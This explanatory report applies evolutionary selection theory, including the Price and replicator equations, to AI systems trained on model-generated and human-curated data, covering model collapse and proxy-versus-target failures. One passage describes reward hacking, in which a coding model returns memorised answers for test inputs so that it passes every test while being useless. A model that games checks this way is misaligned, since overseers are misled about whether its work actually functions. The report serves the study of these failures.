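# Whether an outside evaluator still selects when AI systems generate their own training data and design their successors

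## What it means for an outside evaluator to select

An AI model reaches its users after a long series of choices among alternatives. The model produces outputs, people or automatic tests score them, training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the developer keeps some versions of the model and drops others. At each step, something outside the model determines what is kept. This is becoming more complicated because models now write some of the data that later models learn from, grade some of that data, and do some of the programming and research used to build their successors. Does an outside evaluator still decide which candidates survive, and if so, is that enough to keep the results close to what people wanted? These are separate questions because people may make every decision and still end up with something they did not intend.

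Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, so that its outputs come closer to a set of examples or earn a higher score. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training raises the probability of whatever earned more. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, rather than text that people wrote or measurements they took of the world.

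A variant is anything in this process that someone can keep or discard, such as a single answer, a dataset, a version of a model or the code of a software agent. An outside evaluator is a person, test, measurement or institution that selects which variants to keep, and that the system being evaluated does not determine. The last condition matters most. An exam that people wrote and fixed in advance is an outside evaluator for the model that takes it, unless the model can rewrite the answer key.

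### Selection without biology

The most common short statement of when selection occurs comes from evolutionary genetics. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ (variation).
- Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

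Lewontin pointed out that selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including culture, not only through genes. He added that individuals need not compete for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules copying in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Whoever fills the tube therefore determines which kind will spread, without having to judge each molecule.

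AI development can meet all three conditions. A model gives many different answers to the same question, a filter lets some of them into the next training set, and a model trained on those answers tends to give similar ones. Without the last step, the process is incomplete. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) discusses a population in which disease kills one type faster than another but nobody reproduces. He treats such culling as only part of evolution by natural selection. Picking the best of a hundred answers to show a user is also culling, because it improves what the user sees without changing the model.

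Godfrey-Smith also notes that variation need not be random. Selection can work on variants that are already biased towards improvement, although it may then explain less of the result. This will matter when a capable model designs the variants to be good.

Lewontin's conditions apply equally to selection by a farmer and by a drought, but Darwin distinguished the two while stressing their connection. He wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he chose the name "natural selection" to mark its relation to "man's power of selection", which breeders had used to reshape pigeons and cattle. He then contrasted the two in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote at length in *The Selfish Machine*. "Man selects only for his own good", while nature, in Darwin's figure of speech, selects for the good of the organism. A breeder can also act only on external, visible characters, whereas natural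 conditions test every internal organ. Both differences carry over to AI. The developer has the advantage of choosing the criterion, which no one does for a wild population, but applies it to what is visible, mostly outputs and test scores.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or why some variants succeed more than others. The conditions can therefore hold even when intelligent agents are responsible for either or both. They think whether selection is guided matters more than whether variation is, and they argue that people fully control the "reproduction" of AI systems, meaning which ones get developed, approved and released. They call this the breeder scenario, in contrast to an ecosystem scenario, where systems copy themselves and an open environment determines which ones succeed. Their example was GPT-4, which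 did not bring about its own successor. For later systems, the claim has to be checked case by case.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are a poor guide to how much a population will change, or even to whether it will change at all. Godfrey-Smith reports a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with wealth as the trait. In a population of twelve, four individuals tie as the richest and four as the poorest. Two of the richest four leave two offspring each, two of the poorest four leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Children resemble their parents fairly closely, but some are a little poorer, and the new generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the old one, despite variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

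An equation by George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, makes the cancellation visible. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from a few definitions. Divide a population into types. Each type makes up a share q of the population, has a value z of some trait, and has a fitness w, which for present purposes is the number of copies it leaves. After one round the descendants of that type make up a share q′, and their average trait value is z′. The change in the population's average trait is then

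Δz̄ = Σq′z′ − Σqz

Adding and subtracting Σq′z, which pairs the new shares with the old trait values, splits this into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

In the left-hand sum the trait values stay at their old level and only the shares move. In the right-hand sum the new shares are given and only the trait values move, from parent to descendant. Since a type's new share is its old share multiplied by w/w̄, its fitness relative to the average, the same result takes the form in which textbooks usually print it:

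**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄**

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E(w·Δz), is the average difference in the trait between a variant and its descendants, weighted by fitness, although Frank stresses that this term includes everything the selection term leaves out, even lightning strikes.

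The mathematics assumes very little. Frank notes that descent can even be shared, so that one descendant counts fractionally towards several ancestors. This suits AI, where a model may learn from the outputs of many predecessors. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, states that the definitions of selection and transmission apply outside biology. There is also some precedent among human artefacts. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the equation to compare selection pressures on knowledge that many contributors edit. Applying the equation to AI development is this report's own analysis, not Frank's or Gardner's.

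Suppose there are equal numbers of two variants of a model, A and B, and someone could measure how well each fits what its developers want on a scale from 0 to 1. A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4, so the average is 0.6. The evaluator correctly prefers A, and A leaves three copies while B leaves one.

If copying is faithful, the next generation has three variants at 0.8 and one at 0.4, for an average of 0.7. In the equation, average fitness is 2 and the covariance of fitness and fit is 0.2, so the selection term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The transmission term is zero.

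Now suppose that every copy loses 0.15 when it is made, perhaps because retraining damages something nobody was testing. The three descendants of A stand at 0.65 and the single descendant of B at 0.25. The average is 0.55, lower than at the start. The selection term is still +0.1, but the transmission term is −0.15. The evaluator looked at the right quality, ranked the variants correctly and had full control over which ones multiplied, but the population still got worse, as it would with any loss above 0.1 per copy.

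Selection adds less in each later round. If A's line goes on leaving three copies for every one of B's, selection adds only 0.06 in the second round, because most of the population already descends from A and varies less. Transmission again subtracts 0.15, and the average falls to 0.46. In the third round selection adds less than 0.03. In Gardner's version of the selection term, the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so selection adds nothing when the trait doesn't vary, however strict the evaluator is. Selection can keep offsetting the losses from transmission only if something keeps supplying variants that are better than the current ones.

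The losses in the example are invented and don't predict how real models will behave. In practice, copying can also add to quality, since a redesign that improves every descendant gives a positive transmission term. The equation is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, and some critics have dismissed it for that reason. Frank recounts that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child who does not yet know how football works needs to hear this, and that the equation likewise defines selection rather than forecasting its results. That seems right. The equation can separate two places where things can go wrong, but only experiments can show how large each term is.

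If A leaves more copies than B by pure chance, the covariance for that round is positive even though no one preferred A. Gardner removes chance by defining fitness as the expected number of copies rather than the actual number, which leaves only selection. The part due to sampling is drift, which needs no evaluator. Drift contributes to model collapse, in which models trained on model output over many generations lose rare content and then accuracy.

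### How strong the evaluator has to be

An evaluator can tolerate imperfect copying if it removes faults at least as fast as copying adds them. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, analyzes this balance for harmful mutations. In the simplest genetic model, normal copies become defective at a rate μ, defective copies never turn back, and a defect reduces reproductive success by a fraction s. Mutation and selection then balance when the defective share of the population is μ/s. If one copy in a thousand goes wrong and the defect reduces reproductive success by a tenth, about 1% of the population remains defective. If selection is ten times weaker, the share rises to 10%. If faults arise faster than selection can remove them at any frequency, the whole population becomes defective.

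How often the evaluator selects also matters. Frank observes that more decay can build up when there are more rounds of copying for each round of selection. An evaluator who examines every fifth generation of a model faces five generations of change and can choose only among the lines that remain.

Selection inside a unit counts as a transmission change when whole units are being compared. Frank's example is yeast, in which some shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones and so spread within a cell, although they reduce the cell's own fitness. In terms of selection among cells, this is just a bias in what parents hand on. A model that filters its own outputs before retraining is, again by analogy, in a similar position. It selects by its own standard, but for an outside evaluator who compares finished versions, the effect of that selection is part of the transmission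 term. The evaluator did not choose this effect, which may be helpful or harmful.

### Proxy and target

Usually nobody can measure how well a system fits what the developers want, though the worked example assumed that someone could. The target is what the evaluator's principals, the people it decides for, want from the system. The proxy is the measurable score or judgement that stands in for the target. For example, a company may want software that works for its customers, but score a coding model by the share of automatic tests that its programs pass.

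Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose one program solves a problem correctly except in two unusual cases, and passes eight of ten tests. A second program only recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers, so it passes every test but is useless on any other input. An evaluator who sees only the test results will prefer the second program, and training on that preference will produce more programs like it.

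The same arithmetic applies if the honest program has a fit to the target of 0.8 and the fake one has 0.1. Suppose the fake leaves three copies and the honest one leaves one, all faithful. The average test score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the average fit to the target falls from 0.45 to 0.275. This time transmission contributes nothing to the loss, which comes entirely from the selection term, because fitness covaries positively with the proxy but negatively with the target. An outside evaluator is in charge throughout, but it sees only the test scores, which are improving.

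So a finding that people still decide which variants survive settles less than it may seem to. For each way of building AI systems on the output of earlier ones, three things need to be known:

- **Who produces the variants?** It may be people, a model under instructions from people, or a model that also decides what to try next. The answer affects how much variety there is to choose from and which faults the variants share.
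- **Who decides which ones stay?** A score from a model counts as an outside judgement only if the system under evaluation cannot determine that score. An official who signs off whatever the system recommends decides in name only.
- **What is that decision checked against?** A test suite can be compared with how programs perform in use, and a rater's verdict with facts that the rater did not know. Where no such comparison takes place, a rising score is evidence about the proxy alone.

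## Training on unselected model output

Suppose a model writes all the training data for the next model, which does the same for its own successor, and nobody filters any of it. The outputs vary and later models resemble earlier ones, but nobody favors one output over another. The selection term in the Price equation is then zero apart from chance, so any lasting change must come from drift or transmission. Researchers have studied this arrangement closely because model-written text is spreading on the web, where developers collect much of their training data.

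### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known version of the experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's small language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the original text, they had the model write the next 64, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another in the same way, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

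The measure of damage was perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which expresses how poorly a model predicts that text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

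When later generations trained on no original data, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean that perplexity rose by that amount, since the first model was already at 34, which would put the later models between 54 and 62. In another version of the experiment, every new training set included a random 10% of the original data, and the decline was minor. The two versions aren't entirely comparable, because the models given original data also trained for ten passes instead of five.

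*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* shows how successive models continued a prompt about the building of medieval church towers. The first model wrote muddled sentences about Perpendicular Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because text models often repeat phrases, the team also tried penalising repetition, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

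Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, so rare real content disappeared. At the same time, they introduced errors in the form of some sequences that the first model would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues use "early model collapse" for the stage when a model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, and "late model collapse" for the stage when it has converged on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

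"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces model collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample may miss rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the data accurately (as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps), and the training procedure may have biases. Only the sampling error is drift. The other two are transmission changes that would occur even with unlimited data.

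The models wrote their text by beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable continuations at each step (here five) and drops the rest. This favours common phrasing, so the decline probably came partly from a systematic bias in copying as well as from chance. The team also based later generations on whichever model did best on held-out original text. This was the only outside selection in the experiment, and it was small. The team notes that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

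### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A much simpler case isolates the effect of sampling, with a bell curve standing for the model and numbers drawn from it standing for the training data. The first curve is a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each round, 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve, a new bell curve is fitted to them, and the numbers are discarded. The next round draws from the new curve.

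The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate comes out too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With 100 numbers the factor is 0.99, and the losses multiply:

**Expected variance after t generations = 0.99^t**

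The expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to about 0.7% after 500, even though no one favoured numbers near the middle.

It may look as if the shrinkage is only a flaw in the estimate, which one could repair by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 1 forever. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction the variance falls to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and equal rises and falls don't cancel out, since a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. The average over many runs stays at 1 only because a few runs climb very high. In the median run with 100 samples, the corrected variance is down to about 0.6% after 500 generations. (Without the correction the median run does far worse, at about 0.004%.)

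*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single run ends up away from the truth, rather than by the average error over many runs. It does so because a developer trains one line of large models and can't afford to train hundreds and average over them.

The centre of the curve also moves. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount, and nothing brings it back. In the uncorrected version, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows exactly as fast as the expected variance shrinks, and approaches 1. After 500 generations, the curve is usually a narrow spike about as far from 0 as a single number drawn at random from the original curve would be.

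### Drift in a body of text

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out the corresponding process for written text. His models are n-grams, which predict the next word from the n − 1 words before it by counting what followed those words in the existing text. He chose n-grams because they allow exact calculation, and he doesn't claim that modern language models work this way.

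In the simplest version, each generation of text consists of M words drawn at random, with replacement, from the previous generation. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, with which population geneticists describe gene frequencies in a finite population without selection. If a word makes up a share p of the current text, the probability that a new batch of M words doesn't contain it is

**P(absent) = (1 − p)^M**

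A word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears once on average in a batch of 10,000 words, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For a word five times as common, the chance is only about 0.7%. A word that drops out cannot return, because the next model is trained on text that doesn't contain it.

The expected frequency of every word stays the same from one generation to the next, so nothing selects against rare words. They disappear because random fluctuations eventually take their counts to zero, and a lost word cannot return. A word that fills k of the M places in the text will eventually vanish with probability 1 − k/M, and will otherwise take over the entire text. The word that appears once has a 99.99% chance of vanishing.

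Riis also lets part of the text carry over unchanged each time. In his theorem, this slows the loss but doesn't change the probability of eventual extinction, because that part comes from the current text, which has already lost some words.

He ran the process for twelve generations on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predict each word from the previous two. When each generation replaced all the text, 47% of Doyle's distinct words survived, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. Only 16% to 21% of distinct three-word sequences survived, because all three words had to survive and occur again in the right order. When each generation replaced only a quarter of the text, 82% to 86% of the distinct words survived.

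When half the text was replaced each generation, 84% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, nearly the same as when a quarter was replaced. That is more than the appendix's variance formula suggests, since twelve generations of half replacement should produce about as much drift as nine of full replacement. One possible explanation is that much the same block of original text carried over each time and so served as a fixed reference rather than a random part of the current text.

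Drift removes rare mistakes along with rare words. When Riis added unusual spellings to a clean Austen text, the recursion removed many of them, but it also cut Austen's own rare vocabulary. Because no one separated the errors from the valid words, what survived depended only on frequency.

### Descriptive and normative publication

Riis then asks what happens when writers look further ahead than the model's window before they publish, and distinguishes two publication rules. Under descriptive publication, writers publish text that matches the statistics of existing text. Under normative publication, they first score or check the text against a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty.

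An example in Riis's appendix shows the difference, using the endless sequence 0011 0011 0011. A model that predicts from only the previous symbol learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely after either symbol. It will therefore generate random 0s and 1s, including runs such as 000 that never occur in the original. Under descriptive publication, the pattern disappears because it is deeper than the model's window. The resulting text is "shallow" in Riis's sense, meaning that a short-window model can reproduce all its statistics, and looking further ahead no longer helps. A rule that accepts only continuations that fit the pattern can preserve it.

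Riis measures the remaining depth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a block of text with the short-window model's predictions instead of the true frequencies. A divergence of zero means the text is completely shallow. He compared the two rules over 40 generations, using an alphabet of five symbols, a window of three and blocks of five. The divergence fell below 0.00001 bits in the descriptive run and settled at 2.57 bits in the normative run.

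A heading inside his figure gives 0.109 for the normative run. The caption, the appendix's account of the results, and a remark comparing the value with its theoretical maximum of 4.64 bits all give 2.57, so 0.109 is probably left over from another version of the run. A change of units would not explain the difference, since 2.57 bits is 1.78 nats. Both figures are well above zero, so the contrast holds with either one.

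The normative run shows only that deep structure persists when something outside the loop keeps supplying it. In each generation, 80% of the new text came straight from a target distribution that Riis had fixed in advance, independently of anything the models wrote. The run is much weaker evidence about a filter that can only accept or reject what the models themselves produce. Riis's theorem does cover rules that reweight possible continuations, but it assumes that the standard requires structure no short-window model can generate, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A normative rule also doesn't always involve an outside evaluator, since the standard may be internal, such as whether a proof follows from its axioms.

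### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing

In the Gaussian example, each generation throws away everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is the wrong assumption, because old data stay available while model output piles up beside them. They compared the two arrangements with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, training each generation from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data here were synthetic.)

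Prediction error rose with every generation, at all model sizes, when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the existing data. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable next tokens more often, made the replacement runs deteriorate faster. This fits the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline in the Wikipedia experiment.

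Because the models trained on accumulated data also had more of it, the team added a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so dataset size alone doesn't explain why accumulating data protected the models.

They explain the difference with a chain of linear regressions, in which each model fits a straight-line relation to labels that the previous one generated. Let d be the number of input variables, T the number of data points per generation, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, and n the number of generations. For replacement, they take over a result by Dohmatob and colleagues:

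**Test error (replace) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n**

For accumulation they prove

**Test error (accumulate) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6**

Both formulas start with the same fraction, which equals the first model's error. Under replacement, every generation adds that amount again. Under accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its noise adds to the squared error with a weight of 1/i². These weights sum to no more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. In the growing but purely synthetic dataset, the weight is roughly 1/i, and the sum of the weights grows slowly but without limit.

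| Test error as a multiple of the first model's | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Growing dataset, latest output only | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The bound doesn't rule out all loss, because rare features can disappear while average error looks acceptable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

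### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Whether collapse occurred in that case depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they sort into three families:

- **Error on real data.** Error rises catastrophically, or rises at all, or grows without limit over the generations.
- **The shape of what the model produces.** Variety shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of content vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model invents content with no basis in the real data.
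- **The value of more data.** Adding data improves the model by less than the usual scaling trends would predict.

In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because error had stopped rising.

The founding paper on model collapse includes a theorem that, for a Gaussian, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, though a reader might attribute it to the vanishing variance. They also read the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the founding paper as rising and then settling at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not under the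 one that requires unlimited growth.

The paper forecasts that error on real data will neither rise sharply nor grow without limit in large models, but that an unknown amount of rare content will be lost. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the accumulation experiments, so it is partly a defence of their own result. Its distinction between kinds of collapse still holds.

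Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with data on the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which only a single item remains. When one resamples a text repeatedly, the expected number of generations before this happens is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. This result is reassuring only about total collapse. In the same mathematical model, an item that appears once on average has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, however large the dataset is. More data lowers the threshold at which items become rare enough to lose, but never removes it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that total collapse is only the most extreme outcome, and they regard the loss of rare content as the real danger.

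Others are less optimistic even about average error. Dohmatob and colleagues, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, hold that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data generally still degrade unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, contrary to the usual hope that scale will help.

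*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified kind of neural network in which generations trained on generated data can settle on a structured dataset instead of decaying. The learners are biased towards regular structure, and repeated copying brings out that bias. In the Price equation, this would be a transmission change that does some good, though the paper notes that its theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks.

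### Which regime real training resembles

Complete replacement poorly describes the initial training of large models on web text. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that nobody discards the existing web data after training a model, and that datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They expect the share of human-written data to keep falling but leave open whether it will approach zero.

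Full accumulation isn't realistic either, since training on everything ever collected would take too much compute. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, list a third regime in which data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool. This is probably the closest of the three to web-scale practice, but it is also the least understood mathematically. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that error appeared to stabilise in such experiments but that no one had an analytic theory for it.

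The Gaussian case allows a direct comparison of the other two regimes. With 100 samples per generation and full accumulation, a formula Qiao and colleagues take from earlier work implies that the expected variance levels off at about 98.4% of its original value. Under replacement with the uncorrected estimate, it falls to 0.7% after 500 generations. However, Qiao and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps only the outputs closest to a narrow ideal, variety vanishes even when the data accumulate.

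Conditions closer to replacement can arise where real data are scarce. Qiao and colleagues mention hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records for privacy reasons and often use synthetic data instead.

Large developers also use synthetic data deliberately. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a newsletter article from the time of Llama 3.1, reported that the Llama 3.1, Phi 3 and Claude 3 model families all trained partly on generated data, and that developers were increasingly curating their training data. Experiments that train on unselected output are therefore best read as a baseline showing what happens without an evaluator, since most real pipelines include at least some selection.

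### What retained data does

It is tempting to see the original data as a kind of evaluator, since adding them back prevents most of the damage. But they work differently. Suppose that each new training set contains a fixed share g of original text and that the rest is unselected output from the latest model. On the same 0-to-1 scale of fit as before, the original text stands at 0.8, and each round of training produces a model that falls short of the average of its data by a small amount c. If the latest model stands at q, the next one stands at

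**q′ = 0.8g + (1 − g)q − c**

q settles at 0.8 − c/g, where q′ equals q. If the loss c is 0.02 per round and the share of original text g is 10%, q ends up at 0.6. With 50% original text it ends up at 0.76, and with none it falls by 0.02 every round. The numbers are invented, but the shortfall c/g has the same form as μ/s in the balance between mutation and selection, with the share of original data in the place of selection.

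Population geneticists would call this migration, a steady arrival of individuals from an unchanged source. Migration can restore a word that the model has lost, because the word comes in again with the original text. It doesn't discriminate between the model's outputs. If the model writes one correct answer and one false one, both enter the next training set with equal weight, and the original text only dilutes them. (In full accumulation the original share keeps falling, but each new batch of output also gets less weight, so the result is similar.)

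As long as copying loses anything, the models in this example stay below 0.8, and in the regression formulas no later model does better than the first. If a model writes something better than anything in the original data, that output has no more influence on the next model than its worst mistake. The original data are also only a record of what people happened to write, which may differ from what the developers want. To move the models from that record towards what the developers want, someone has to choose among the outputs, or some procedure has to check them.

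## People choosing among model outputs

Midjourney, a popular image generator, answers each request with four pictures, and the user asks for a larger version of the one they like best. A dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which developers can use to train later models. Users are only choosing pictures for themselves, but their choices also influence what the next model will learn. In Riis's terms, this is normative publication, with popular taste as the standard.

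Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this voting leads if it goes on for many generations of a model. Their idealised loop has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs at random. For the image generators, K is 4.
2. A user picks one. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and the chance that they pick x is proportional to e^r(x).
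3. The developer trains the next model on the picks alone, and the loop starts again.

The rule in the second step is a standard model of human choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. It allows for inconsistent users. If one of two outputs has a reward 0.69 higher, users choose it two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time.

### The replicator equation

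Suppose that each new model reproduces the mix of picks exactly, and write pₜ(x) for the probability that the model of generation t produces x. As K becomes very large, every menu of options resembles the model's whole output, so each output faces the same competition and only its own appeal makes a difference. The update then becomes

**pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]**

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over everything the current model produces. An output with twice the average appeal doubles its share in one round.

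Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation, in its version for separate generations. The same rule for changing shares underlies the Price equation. Fitness here is e^r, which the users set by clicking. The model copies their picks perfectly, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for all of the change.

The replicator equation only changes the shares of types that already exist, so if the first model never draws a certain kind of picture, clicking on other pictures will not produce it. Fitness is also relative, so a mediocre picture spreads if the alternatives are worse.

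Selection is weaker when users have fewer outputs to choose from. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose among K outputs, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in a round. If users choose among four pictures, a picture's share can at most quadruple, however much they love it.

### Reward goes up and variety runs out

Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

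**E[e^r] next round ≥ E[e^r] now + (K − 1)/K · Var(e^r)/e^r\***

Here r\* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The factor (K − 1)/K is zero when users see only one picture, one half when they choose between two, and three quarters when they choose among four.

The Price equation explains why the variance appears. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance of fitness and trait is the variance of fitness, and for large K the average rises by exactly Var(e^r)/E[e^r]. The formula above has the maximum in place of the average, so it is a lower bound. Eventually the average reaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero.

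By a further theorem, if the first model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to that model's own distribution restricted to those outputs. For example, suppose users like sunsets and mountains equally and prefer them to everything else, and the first model drew three sunsets for every mountain. The final model draws only sunsets and mountains, still at three to one.

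This result is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting chatbots to people's ratings. In RLHF, developers train a model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving away from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β). In the large-K limit, t rounds of curation multiply it by e^(tr), which is the same thing with

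**β = 1/t**

Ten rounds of curation therefore correspond to RLHF with β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds to β = 0.01. Developers using RLHF choose β, partly to limit reward hacking. In the curation loop, β falls with every generation without anyone choosing it, which weakens that limit.

### The same arithmetic for right and wrong answers

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are of a certain type, and raters favour this type two to one over all the others. In the large-K limit, the odds of an answer being this type double every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 1,024 to 99 after ten rounds.

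| Round | Share of the favoured type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 14 | 99% |

With menus of four, the same preference takes the type to about 56% after ten rounds, and it passes 91% in the fourteenth.

Suppose the favoured type is the correct answer to a difficult question and all the other answers are wrong. Accuracy rises from 1% to 91% in ten rounds. If the favoured type is instead a fluent, confident mistake and all the other answers are correct, accuracy falls from 99% to 9%. In both cases, the average appeal to raters rises from 1.01 to 1.91, and the raters alone decide what survives. The reward r records which answers they pick but not why, so it is only a proxy for accuracy.

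Ferbach and colleagues showed a mild form of this problem in an experiment. They pretrained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round the generator made 50,000 new images, and they kept 2,500 to retrain it on. An image classifier with 92.39% accuracy took the place of human users, as an AI judge might in practice.

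When the reward was the classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the generator moved towards producing only airplanes over ten rounds, as the theory predicts. Then the team rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward was supposed to be neutral between the classes, but their shares became more and more unequal. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so a preference for clear pictures became a preference for certain subjects. (The team plotted one run per figure, and reports that three independent runs varied little.)

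Human raters can unintentionally introduce a similar bias. Ferbach and colleagues mention Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of rated AI images. Its documentation includes a warning that most of the raters were from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model trained on those ratings later helped filter LAION-Aesthetics, a much larger collection.

### Mixing in real data

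The loop is less extreme if each training set also contains real data. When the training data was one third picks and two thirds real photographs, the CIFAR-10 classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

Ferbach and colleagues prove both parts of this result in general form. Average appeal ends up higher than in the real data if users like some real items more than others. The distance from the real data stays bounded if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs they choose from. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter. This limit makes sense because an output's frequency can grow up to K-fold in a round, and a share below 1/K keeps that growth from compounding.

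Real data holds back good outputs as well as bad ones, though. Suppose half of every training set is real data, in which the answer type that wins two to one stays at its starting share of 1%. In the large-K limit, the type then settles at about 7% instead of taking over. If only a tenth of the data is real, it settles at about 80%. This is a useful safeguard when the type is a confident mistake, but when the type is the correct answer, using half real data prevents almost all the improvement that the raters could have brought about.

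### Votes that users cast to mislead

In the basic model, every click expresses the same preference. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that sends fake users to a rival's platform to pick the wrong pictures. Let φ be the share of hostile users and s(x) the reward that describes their picks. For large K, the update rule that Wei and Zhang derive implies that the genuine users' average appeal changes by

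**(1 − φ) · Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ · Cov(e^r, e^s)/E[e^s]**

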